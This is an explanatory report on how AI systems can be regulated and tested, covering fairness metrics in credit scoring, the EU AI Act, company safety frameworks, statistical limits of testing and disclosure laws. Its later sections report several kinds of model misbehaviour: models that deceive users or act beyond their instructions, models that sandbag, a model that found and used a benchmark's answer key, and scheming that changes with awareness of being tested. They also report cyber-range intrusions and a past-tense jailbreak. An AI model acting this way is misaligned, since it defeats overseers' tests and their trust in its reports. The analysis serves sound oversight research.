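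The bank wants the model anyway, because the two kinds of mistake do not cost the same. The model would have prevented 700 defaults and turned away 900 good customers, so it pays for itself once a default costs the bank about 1.3 times as much as losing a good customer, which is very likely for most loans. That calculation leaves out customers' losses, such as that of a woman who would have repaid and who needed the loan for a car to get to work. If the regulator thinks her loss should count, it could limit the share of refusals that are mistaken. The model would exceed almost any such limit, since 56% of its refusals were mistaken.

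The provider also decides which years and which borrowers to test on, and a small sample cannot reliably show whether a system meets a strict threshold.

### Fair by which measure?

A regulator can pick one measure of accuracy and enforce it, but common measures of fairness can contradict each other, as they did in the dispute over COMPAS, the American tool for predicting reoffending. ProPublica found bias by comparing error rates among people who did not reoffend. The developer compared people the tool had labelled high risk and found that black and white defendants among them reoffended at similar rates. Both calculations were right. Chouldechova (2017) proved in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that a tool which passes the developer's test must generally fail a test of equal error rates if the groups reoffend at different rates. In the Florida data that both sides used, 51% of black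 defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended.

The proof needs only arithmetic. Suppose the bank has 1,000 applicants from group A, of whom 50% would default, and 1,000 from group B, of whom 20% would. For both groups, the model has a *detection rate* of 0.7, meaning that it refuses 70% of the people who would default, and a *precision* of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the people it refuses would have defaulted.

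Group A has 500 people who would default and 500 good customers, who would repay. The model refuses 350 of the defaulters. They make up 70% of its refusals in the group, so it refuses 500 people in total, including 150 good customers. The *false alarm rate* is therefore 150 out of 500, or 30%. Group B has 200 people who would default and 800 good customers. The model refuses 140 of the defaulters and 200 people in total, including 60 good customers, so the false alarm rate is 60 out of 800, or 7.5%. A good customer from group A is four times as likely to be refused as one from group B.

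The same steps work for any numbers. If a share *p* of a group of *N* people would default and the detection rate is *d*, the model refuses *dpN* defaulters. With a precision of *v*, its refusals total *dpN*/*v*, of which *dpN*(1 − *v*)/*v* are mistaken. Dividing by the (1 − *p*)*N* good customers gives the false alarm rate:

*F* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *d*.

If *v* and *d* are the same for both groups but *p* is not, *F* must differ too, unless the model never refuses a good customer. In that case, *v* is 1 and *F* is zero for both groups.

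A regulator can require equal false alarm rates, but something else must then become unequal. The table shows what each choice would mean for group A, with group B unchanged.

| What the rule makes equal | What differs | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision and detection | False alarm rate | 30% | 7.5% |
| Precision and false alarms | Detection rate | 17.5% | 70% |
| Detection and false alarms | Precision | 90% | 70% |

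Under the middle rule, the bank would have to lend to more than four-fifths of the group A applicants who would default. The last rule looks more attractive, but it requires a much better model for group A, which the provider may not be able to build. The bank could also equalise the error rates, and so satisfy the rule, by making the model worse for group B. It would refuse 180 more of that group's good customers, raising their false alarm rate to 30% as well, and nobody in group A would benefit.

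A fairness rule therefore has to specify which rates must match, between which groups, and how large a gap is acceptable. It should also reflect how the score will be used. Chouldechova notes that some tools for predicting reoffending exist to direct help to high-risk people. Similarly, in lending, a false alarm does less harm if it leads to an offer of debt advice than if it leads to a refusal. The default rates also need examining. If lenders used to charge group A higher interest, more of its members will have defaulted for that reason, and a model with equal precision across groups will perpetuate the disadvantage.

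Measurement is still useful. Legislators can use the formula to see what each choice would give up, and to catch a provider that falsely promises equality on every measure. They still have to make the choice themselves, because fairness is, in Chouldechova's words, "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

### Trustworthiness as acceptable risk

Under the AI Act, such choices generally depend on whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The Act bans uses whose risks legislators considered unacceptable, and Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to reduce other risks until they judge the remaining risk acceptable. Laux and colleagues argue that the EU has thereby confused trustworthiness with acceptable risk.

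Part of their objection is that an institution earns trustworthiness over time, through continuing controls, communication and accountability. They therefore see little sense in labelling a complex system trustworthy before anyone has used it. A recession could make the credit model's label outdated.

Laux and colleagues also object that developers will mostly decide for themselves whether the risks are acceptable, even though they have a commercial interest in the answer. Citizens may see the same risks very differently. The draft Act defined roles for providers, users and several kinds of authority, but none for the people a system makes decisions about. There is also little evidence that the Act's approach will win the public's trust. Laux and colleagues reviewed research on trust in public-sector AI, and none of the empirical studies had EU citizens as participants.

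*How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment* is more favourable to the Act. In this account, risk categories give people workable proxies for trustworthiness, which they cannot check themselves. High-risk systems must carry the CE marking, also found on toys and electrical goods in Europe, to show that they conform to the Act. The bank can rely on the mark without repeating the tests, much as most people trust a plug or a lift, and regulators oversee the process behind it. Regulators can also challenge a provider's claim that a risk is "acceptable", because the provider has to write down its reasoning.

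The Act as adopted meets some of the criticism. Risk management must continue throughout a system's life, and providers must monitor how their systems perform after sale. Applicants have gained a right to an explanation, and a bank that uses AI for credit scoring must assess the effect on fundamental rights. The Act does less to answer the objection about who judges trustworthiness. For credit scoring, the provider carries out the conformity assessment without an outside body, so the CE marking on the bank's model records the provider's own conclusion. Such a model is harder to trust than a plug, partly because people broadly agree on what a safe plug is but not on how many good customers a bank may refuse.

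### Who writes the standards?

The EU expects technical standards to make words such as "appropriate" and "acceptable" more specific. In May 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations that bring together Europe's national standards bodies, to write standards for the Act. If a provider follows one of these *harmonised standards*, Article 40 gives it a *presumption of conformity*, which means a regulator must assume that the system meets the requirements the standard covers unless there is evidence that it does not. The presumption applies only after the Commission has published the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal. Providers may demonstrate compliance in some other way, but few are likely to want the extra work and uncertainty.

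CEN and CENELEC missed their original deadline of April 2025. They had started work before legislators agreed on the final text. Existing international standards helped only a little because they mostly concern risks to the organisation using AI, while the Act concerns risks to people's health, safety and rights. The process is also slow because experts from many countries have to reach consensus before national bodies comment and vote. The first draft, on quality management, went out for national comment in October 2025. That month, CEN and CENELEC also agreed to skip a voting stage for the most delayed standards, aiming to finish them by the end of 2026. The delay was a main reason for postponing the high-risk duties to December 2027.

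Even finished standards may leave the hardest choices open. A quality management standard specifies which procedures a provider should have, but a provider that follows them all can still produce a model with a 30% false alarm rate for one group.

If the standards do set such limits, critics can object that engineers are settling political questions. Standards committees draw heavily on experts from industry, and voters cannot remove their members. Laux and colleagues cite the principle from political theory that experts' greater knowledge does not entitle them to a greater political say. A practical reply is that a parliament could hardly write error metrics for every kind of AI system, and that any it did write would be bad.

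Each point is right about a different step. Engineers are the best people to say how to estimate a false alarm rate and how many cases the estimate needs. Whether good customers in group A should bear four times the risk of a mistaken refusal is not an engineering question, and a committee that recommends equal precision has answered it, perhaps without noticing. Article 41 of the Act offers a way to separate the two steps by letting the Commission adopt its own *common specifications* where standards are late or inadequate. That would at least put the decision with a body that answers to the European Parliament.

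### When a company sets its own bar

For frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, companies make most of these choices themselves. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets High and Critical thresholds for dangerous capabilities. A model that reaches Critical needs safeguards even during development, and the company does not deploy a model that reaches High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. "Sufficiently" is as open to interpretation here as "acceptable" is in the AI Act. A group of senior staff recommends the safeguards, OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

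OpenAI also decides when a model has reached a threshold, and can revise the framework. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising it in August 2026, as its Astra model neared the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Rewriting a rule just as it is about to apply looks suspicious, though the new monitoring increased computing needs by about 20%. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published on 1 September, concluded that the model had reached Critical.

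Later that month OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the model showed what the company regarded as high levels of deception, and that it would go beyond what users had asked without checking with them. These are serious faults in a model that OpenAI had expected to carry out more complex tasks with less human help, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026).

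The decision is good evidence that a company's own standard can stop a product, even when that hurts the company. But OpenAI chose the tests, decided how much deception was too much, and judged the results. A regulator would need to know all three to check the decision. A rival with a lower standard could also have released the same model.

Competition could also lead OpenAI to lower its own safety requirements. The company has said that it may adjust them if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, although it would first confirm that the risks had changed and would acknowledge the adjustment publicly. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, proposes a starting point for shared safety standards. Such standards would reduce the pressure to match the least careful competitor if they bound every developer. A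 regulator could let the companies design the deception tests, since they know their models best, and itself set the maximum level of deception allowed for release.

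## Can testing find the limits of an AI system?

A limit on an AI system's error rate or level of deception is useful to a regulator only if some test can show whether the system stays within it. Regulators of other machines usually make testing manageable by first specifying what the machine is for and the conditions in which it may run.

### Fixing the conditions first

For automated vehicles, engineers do this with an *operational design domain*, the term the standards body SAE International uses for the conditions in which a driving system is meant to work, such as road type, area, speed, weather and time of day. A robotaxi's domain might be the streets of one city, at up to 45 miles an hour, without snow. If conditions move outside the domain, for example when snow starts to fall, a system with a driver behind the wheel alerts the driver to take over, and one without a driver has to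 bring the car to a safe stop. Nobody has to show that the car can drive everywhere, but a good record in Phoenix does not show that it can drive in Boston in January.

In the United States, the FDA authorises a medical device for a stated use, such as flagging possible bleeding on adults' brain scans. A manufacturer that wants to market the device for children generally has to return with new evidence. Learned models change more often than other devices, so a December 2022 law lets the manufacturer agree on changes with the FDA in advance. The manufacturer's *predetermined change control plan* describes the planned changes, how it will test each one, and what could go wrong. It can then make those changes without a new application.

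The AI Act's *intended purpose* serves a similar function for high-risk systems, but the provider writes it and can make it broad. A narrow purpose for the bank's credit model might cover only loans under €10,000 to applicants with at least two years of credit history, while unemployment stays below 8%. Outside those conditions, the software would return no score and a person would decide.

### How many clean trials are enough?

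Within fixed conditions, a simple calculation shows how much a clean test record is worth. Suppose a system makes a serious error in a share *p* of all cases. It gets through one case without such an error with probability 1 − *p*, and through *n* independent cases with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The worst system that could still plausibly have produced a clean record is one for which this probability is 5%:

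(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If *n* independent trials show no failure, the failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. The 95% describes the method, since a system with a higher failure rate would have less than a 5% chance of passing all *n* trials.

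Suppose the regulator allows the bank's model one serious error in 10,000 loan decisions, such as scoring an applicant on another person's records. Setting 3/*n* equal to 1/10,000 gives *n* = 30,000, so the provider needs 30,000 trials without an error. If one error appears, the calculation has to include the probability of exactly one failure as well as none. The condition becomes approximately e^(−λ)(1 + λ) = 0.05, where λ = *np*. This gives λ ≈ 4.74, so the provider needs about 47,400 trials in total.

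| Serious errors found | Trials needed to support a limit of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 47,400 |
| 2 | 63,000 |
| 3 | 77,500 |

The regulator should fix the number of trials in advance. A provider that extends the test each time an error appears gets several chances to pass, which lowers the real confidence below 95%.

A bank that receives 5,000 applications a year would need six years to reach 30,000 error-free decisions, and someone would have to check every one. Testing would take even longer for cars. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they kill no more often than American drivers, who then caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

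An overall limit is also a poor guide to the error rate for small groups. If only 300 of the 30,000 test cases were recent immigrants, finding no errors would limit the error rate for them to 1%, a hundred times the limit for applicants as a whole.

The rule applies only if the test cases resemble real use, the system does not change after testing, and it behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested. A frozen scoring model in a stable economy comes close to meeting these conditions, but a general-purpose model can fail all three.

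### When the conditions change

The test cases resemble real use only if they are a fair sample of the cases the system will handle. Thirty thousand applications from a year of growth show little about how the system will perform in a recession, and adding more from the same year would not help.

Even a test on a fair sample may not show how a model will behave on other data. D'Amour and colleagues (2020) called this problem *underspecification*. Suppose the provider trains ten versions of its credit model that differ only in their random starting weights, and all ten do equally well on the test. One might rely mainly on income, and another on postcode, which correlates with income in the test data. If rents rise and well-paid families move into cheaper postcodes, the version that relies on postcode will start refusing good customers. The provider could not have learned this from the test,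 because the two versions gave the same answers on the test data.

D'Amour and colleagues found this pattern in working systems. Image classifiers that scored almost the same on ordinary tests differed much more on distorted pictures, and models that detect eye disease in retinal photographs differed more on images from a type of camera absent from their training data. They recommended *stress tests*, which vary the conditions that matter. A provider could test its ten versions on applicants whose income and postcode do not match, but only if someone thinks of that test first.

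Changing only the format of a question can affect how safe a language model appears in testing. A multiple-choice safety test is easy to mark, but the deployed model will write free text or work as an agent. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports that measured safety differs by about 5 to 20 percentage points between such formats, and the size of the difference cannot be predicted from one format alone. A provider that has to show "an appropriate level of accuracy" under the AI Act could truthfully report the result from whichever format gave the better figure.

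### When the system changes

A good test result applies only to the version of the system that was tested. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, describes a study in which researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores stayed about the same. A bank that made its loan chatbot friendlier might therefore make it less reliable, and repeating the provider's standard tests would not reveal the problem.

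A model's abilities can also grow without changes to its weights. Bengio and colleagues note that developers can improve results by letting a model use more computing power while it works on an answer. Its limits therefore depend partly on how much computing power the user is willing to pay for.

Developers release new versions of AI models faster than testers can carefully evaluate them. On 26 October 2026 the research group Epoch AI published tests of models on its own work, in which Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra performed best. When it published a follow-up on 17 November, it was already testing their successors, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. The FDA's change plans work for updates because the manufacturer decides when to make them and can test each one first. A bank that uses someone else's model over the internet may be unable to do either.

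### Models with no list of tasks

The rule of three requires a definition of a trial, which for the credit model is one application. A general-purpose model has no finite list of tasks to sample from, so developers mostly use *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of questions or exercises, and assume that the score reflects some broader ability.

That assumption often lacks support. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading research conferences. Many were meant to measure abstract qualities, such as reasoning or harmlessness, that their papers did not clearly define, and only 16% of the papers used statistical tests to compare models. On a benchmark of 100 questions, a model that answers 84 correctly may be no better than one that answers 80, because chance alone often produces a gap of that size.

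Bengio and colleagues call the difference between performance in tests before release and performance in the real world the *evaluation gap*. One reason for the gap is that many benchmarks do not measure what they are supposed to. A model can often answer a multiple-choice question correctly by using a shortcut that would not help in practice. Another reason is that a good score may not carry over to real users. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of more than 300,000 medical interactions in which models with strong benchmark results still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers. They also argue that nobody can foresee every way a model might fail. For example, some models that refuse a harmful request will answer it if the user phrases it in the past tense.

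Epoch AI's recent work shows how much benchmark results can differ from performance on real tasks. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that developers sometimes train models to a benchmark, and that benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade. Epoch therefore gave models its own everyday tasks, such as planning research projects and graphic design, and judged the results as it would judge a person's. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the standard for an Epoch employee on any task. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied for first on Epoch's benchmark index, but GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65% on the real tasks, 17 points less than Fable 5.2.

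These tasks come from one research organisation, and its own staff did the grading. Still, a bank choosing between the two models by benchmark score would have seen almost no difference. Hong also found weaknesses that a benchmark with fixed answers can easily miss. On research tasks the models relied on their first attempts, and they preferred their own output to better work by people.

### What a failed attempt proves

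Tests can understate a model's dangerous abilities, even though the Epoch results might suggest that benchmarks only overstate what models can do. A model may fail only because the tester gave it poor instructions, too little time or the wrong tools. *Capability elicitation* is the effort to get a model to show the most it can do. Testers may give it better tools, more attempts and extra training, or switch off its safeguards, but these steps don't guarantee that they have found its maximum. Bengio and colleagues add that in experiments some models have *sandbagged*, or performed worse in tests than they could.

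The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, looks for such abilities by letting models attack simulated company networks known as *cyber ranges*. In April 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended range. AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Earlier ranges had contained a weak path for models to find, but *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AI Security Institute, 2026) describes Zero Energy as having no intentionally planted way in.

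OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at the Zero Energy range. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that both of Sol's successors broke in on every completed run. Constantin gives 11 completed runs for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The median successful run cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI's chief executive wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer". A regulator who had only Sol's result might have concluded that such models could not break into a well-secured network.

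The reasoning behind the rule of three applies to these runs too. Twelve successes in twelve attempts show, with 95% confidence, that GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate on that network is above 78%. A tester learns less from failures. If Sol had failed twelve times in a row, its true success rate could still have been as high as 22%, which matters because an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success.

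The AI Security Institute (AISI) ran the models with their cyber safeguards off. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. It fairly concludes that the result does not show that a user of the public version could break into a real company. AISI itself says that its ranges lack active defenders and penalties for setting off alarms. But these caveats concern how far the success would carry over to real targets, and they do not make Sol's failures a better guide to what its successors could do.

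Earlier tests of single skills had given little warning of such a jump. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular reports that GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on the company's simulated network attacks and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94%. Even a six-point gap can matter in a long attack, because errors add up. If an attack needed 30 independent steps and allowed no second tries, a model that got each step right 94% of the time would complete about 16% of attacks, while one that got 99.9% right would complete 97%. Real attacks are less rigid, but the example suggests how a small gain in each skill can remove what looked like a firm limit.

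Irregular also wrote that the capabilities it observed did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets. AISI tested the same model on different targets and got a different result. Irregular was careful to describe only what it had observed, without saying what the model could not do.

OpenAI took a similar approach with its Critical threshold. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help. OpenAI's preliminary tests did not establish that Astra could do this, but the company said that it "cannot rule out" that the model had reached the threshold. That wording puts the burden on showing that a model is below the threshold. This is a sensible rule for severe risks, although a company still has to decide how much evidence is enough.

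### Can models tell that they are being tested?

The rule of three also assumes that a system behaves the same way in tests as in use. As Rost warned, the most capable models may not meet this assumption because they can recognise a test. Researchers call this ability *evaluation awareness*, a term that need not imply consciousness.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. They collected 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They showed each record to a model and asked, for instance, whether the exchange served a practical task or measured the model's performance. Because models respond differently to different wordings, they tried 20 questions on a fifth of the records and chose up to five that worked best for each model. Each record's score was the share of answers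 that called it a test.

They report the results as AUC, which here is the chance that a test gets a higher score than a piece of real use. Again, 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Developer | Oldest model tested | Newest model tested |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5: 0.76 | Claude Opus 4.6: 0.89 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1: 0.78 | GPT-5.4: 0.83 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 0.76 | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 0.87 |

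Four open-weight models scored between 0.78 and 0.81. Each company's newest model did best, though Haiku is a small model and Opus a large one, so they differ in more than age. All 12 models are older than today's leading models.

Even Opus 4.6 would rank about one pair in nine in the wrong order, and models also mistake real use for testing. When Li and colleagues had six models judge real coding sessions, about half of the answers called the sessions tests. The clues can also be ambiguous. One task asked for a financial spreadsheet and mentioned that someone would grade the final message. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro took the grading as a clear sign of a test, but GPT-5.4 read the task as ordinary business because real work also gets reviewed.

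The figures depend on how researchers collect them. Every model rated sessions by Claude Opus 4.5 as more like real use than sessions by other models, whatever the task. The model that wrote the sessions accounted for 11.25% of the variation in scores, enough to change which models ranked as most aware. The wording of the question also mattered. On one set of software tasks, GPT-5.4 almost never called the exchange a test when asked about the exchange's motivation, but nearly always did when asked about its origin. A regulator who set a maximum for evaluation awareness would need to specify which records and questions to use in measuring it.

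Li and colleagues asked the models directly about testing, so they treat their results as an upper limit on what models would notice without prompting. This assumes that the models answered honestly, which nobody has verified. Their experiment also doesn't show whether a model that detects a test behaves differently as a result.

### Does detection change behaviour?

In *The Evaluation Differential*, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026) gathered evidence on this from the companies' own publications. They ran no new experiments, so their account depends on what the companies chose to release.

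In one case, a model scored higher on a test of ability because it recognized the test. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6, while taking a web-research benchmark called BrowseComp, noticed that the questions were oddly specific. It guessed which benchmark it was taking, found the answer key and used it. Its score on the questions it answered this way did not measure research in the ordinary sense.

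OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, trained models not to *scheme* (act covertly against their instructions). Covert actions became less common, but the models also became more aware that they might be in a test. Covert actions increased when the researchers suppressed reasoning about being tested and fell when they introduced it. This is strong evidence that awareness of testing affects behaviour, because the researchers changed the awareness itself. Li and colleagues also cite several studies in which altering the internal signals linked to test detection changed models' safety-related behaviour. All of these experiments took place in artificial settings, so they show that detection can change behaviour but not how often it does in real use.

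A model's written output is a poor guide to whether it has detected a test. Anthropic used an interpretability method to look for signs of detection inside a model. It found them on 26% of problems in a software benchmark and 16% in a test of destructive coding, but in under 1% of real conversations that users had agreed to share. In a different alignment test, Claude Opus 4.7 said it suspected a test in about 9% of transcripts. Li and colleagues found that models called real coding sessions tests about half the time, which seems to conflict with the figure of under 1%, but they asked the models directly, while Anthropic looked for unprompted signs in conversations. Anthropic did not report whether the models behaved differently on the problems where it found those signs.

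Vishwarupe and colleagues define the *evaluation differential* as

ED = *P*_T − *P*_D,

where *P*_T is how often a model does something in test-like conditions and *P*_D is how often it does so in conditions like real use. They give a hypothetical example. A model schemes in 5% of tests, and its developer claims that it will scheme in no more than 10% of real cases. If other evidence suggests that testing suppresses scheming by 20 percentage points, then ED is −0.20 and the real rate is 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.25. The model passed the test but would break the limit.

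An average score cannot reveal this difference. Vishwarupe and colleagues prove this with two hypothetical models. One behaves safely in every test but never in real use, and the other behaves safely half the time in both. If tests and real use are weighted equally, both models score 50%, however many runs the tester adds.

Detection also weakens the rule of three. Suppose the bank's agent detects 90% of tests and makes no serious errors in those. Only one trial in ten then shows how it really behaves, so 30,000 clean trials support a limit of 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000. If it detects every test, a clean record supports no limit. Nobody knows this share for a real loan agent. Li and colleagues' AUC figures do not supply it, because they measure how well a model ranks records, not how often it would act on a suspicion.

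Some claims hold up better than others if a model detects that it is being tested. Zero Energy showed that two models can break into a particular network, which is true whether or not they knew they were in a simulation. Claims about how often a model does something are weaker, and claims that a model rarely deceives anyone are the weakest, since deception is the kind of behaviour a model has most reason to hide during a test.

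### What better tests could establish

Testers can partly fix each of these problems. *Safety Under Scaffolding* recommends making test cases more like real use by testing a model in every setup its developer or deployers intend to use. Testers would run the bank's agent with its actual tools and instructions, in addition to asking the underlying model multiple-choice questions. The results would hold for those setups but provide little evidence about others.

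Li and colleagues want developers to publish how easily models can detect each benchmark, next to the safety results. Measuring this is cheap, since they estimate that repeating their main experiments would cost $2,627. Regulators should give a good safety result less weight if the benchmark is easy to detect, but a low detection figure is reassuring only if the model answered the questions honestly.

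Researchers at OpenAI tried to make tests harder to recognise by having a new model rewrite the last reply in real conversations. Li and colleagues checked how well this removes traces of the original model. Even after they replaced the last nine messages, the original model's identity still accounted for about 10% of the variation in scores. They advise using records of real use from the same model family as the model being tested.

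Vishwarupe and colleagues propose an audit called TRACE, which checks what a company can justifiably conclude from a test. The auditor writes down the exact claim, such as that a model "schemes in no more than 10% of cases", and the conditions of real use it should cover. The auditor then runs the same tasks under test-like and realistic conditions, removing possible clues that the model is being tested one at a time to see which change its behaviour. The result is a narrower claim that the evidence can support. For the training against scheming, the narrower claim would be that covert actions became less frequent in the reported tests, partly because the models were more aware of being tested.

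TRACE is still a proposal, and its designers have applied it only to published cases. Its weakest point is the choice of realistic conditions. A developer who chooses alone can pick favorable conditions, so Vishwarupe and colleagues want outsiders to be able to contest the choice. For some tasks, nobody can construct a realistic version, and TRACE then leaves the claim undetermined.

A model's failure on a test is not enough to show that it cannot do the task. Bengio and colleagues describe the *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. A developer could argue that skilled testers gave the model better tools than an attacker would have, and that it still failed at much easier versions of the task. This leaves a margin for abilities the testers missed. Sol's successors were so much stronger that the developer would have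 to make the argument again for each new model.

*A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an opinion piece on the OECD's AI website, recommends that testing also continue after release, and argues that companies that deploy a model may need different tests from those its developer runs. Results from real use avoid most of the problems of artificial tests, but they accumulate slowly and arrive after people have been exposed to the errors. After a year and 5,000 decisions without a serious error, the bank could support an upper limit on the serious error rate of 6 in 10,000, which is six times too high, though common errors would show up much sooner.

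The bank can also reduce what it needs to test by restricting what its agent can do. If the agent can only read applicants' statements and draft letters, and has no connection to the payment system, the bank can list the agent's tasks and test a sample of them. Engineers similarly limit testing of a self-driving car to its operational design domain, the conditions it is designed to drive in, such as the streets of one city. The bank's test results apply only while the restrictions are in place. Standard software can prevent the agent from breaching them through ordinary mistakes, but the bank would have to test separately whether they could contain a model as good at breaking into networks as GPT-6.2 Astra.

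## How much have published disclosures and incident reports revealed?

A bank that builds a loan agent on a general-purpose model can restrict and test the agent, but it gets most of its information about the underlying model from the model's developer. Regulators also depend largely on the developer. Developers used to decide for themselves what to publish, but California and the EU now require some disclosures, and New York will from January 2027. Researchers have begun to check how much people can learn from these disclosures.

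### What developers must publish

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers *frontier models*, defined as general-purpose models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. Its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a *safety framework* that describes, among other things, how the developer decides whether a model's capabilities could be catastrophic, what safeguards it then applies, and how it uses outside assessors. The developer must follow the framework, review it every year, and publish the new version with a justification within 30 days of any material change.

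The developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model. Much of it is basic information, such as the release date, the languages the model supports and its intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They may redact trade secrets and security details, but must describe what kind of information they removed and why.

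SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. The incident must also involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. A model wrongly refusing loans to 100,000 people would not qualify, and the developer does not have to publish the error rates a bank would want to see.

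Companies also use models internally, sometimes long before releasing them. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. These summaries are confidential. The July 2025 version of the bill would have required companies to publish the assessments, which no major developer was doing at the time (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). According to a later California Legislature analysis, legislators dropped this requirement and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

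The New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026) sets out the RAISE Act, which copies much of California's text. New York asks companies to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject in the framework, while California asks only how they approach it. New York's regulator must agree to any change in the schedule for internal-use summaries and can require further disclosures by rule. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that California protects employees who report dangers, while New York instead has a registration scheme for developers.

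The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models, notes that companies that decline to sign, such as Meta, must show by other adequate means that they comply. Signatories write a safety framework and a report on each model, mainly for the European Commission's AI Office. The Code covers much the same dangers as SB 53 and, according to METR, also covers harmful manipulation.

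| | California | New York | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Models covered | More than 10^26 training operations | More than 10^26 | Models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 |
| Safety framework | Public | Public | To the AI Office, with a public summary where necessary |
| Risk from internal use | Confidential summary, normally every three months | Confidential summary, normally every three months | Part of the report to the AI Office |
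| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For a company with annual revenue of $10 billion, the maximum fine would be $1 million in California and $300 million in the EU. Illinois has passed a similar law that takes effect in January 2027. It is the first to require independent safety audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

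### Scores and registers

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities produce, scores developers out of 100 for how much they disclose about building their models, what the models can do and how people use them. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95 that year, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The 2025 edition's new questions and added companies, such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, may explain part of the fall.

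A company can score high on the index by disclosing many kinds of information, even if its models are unsafe or nobody can use what it discloses. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include two of the index's creators, says it is unclear which practical benefit, such as privacy or copyright protection, each of the index's questions about training data is supposed to bring.

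Governments have struggled to disclose their own systems. Britain requires central government departments to publish a record of each algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions about the public. In March 2025, a parliamentary committee complained that the register had held only 33 records that January. California law requires an inventory of the high-risk automated systems that state agencies use. The news site CalMatters reported in 2025 that agencies had declared none, although the state's prison service used scores that predict reoffending. Such an inventory leaves out any system that an agency is unwilling to call high-risk. Even a full entry might omit what matters most to the people affected. A resident of Rotterdam could have learned from a register that the Dutch government was using SyRI to look for fraud, but not which facts about her would count as signs of fraud.

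### Changes that readers cannot see

Safety frameworks are promises about the future, so readers need to know when a company changes them. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every available public version from the twelve developers that published a framework after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Zhu then compared the changes in the text with each company's account of them, such as a list of changes or a blog post.

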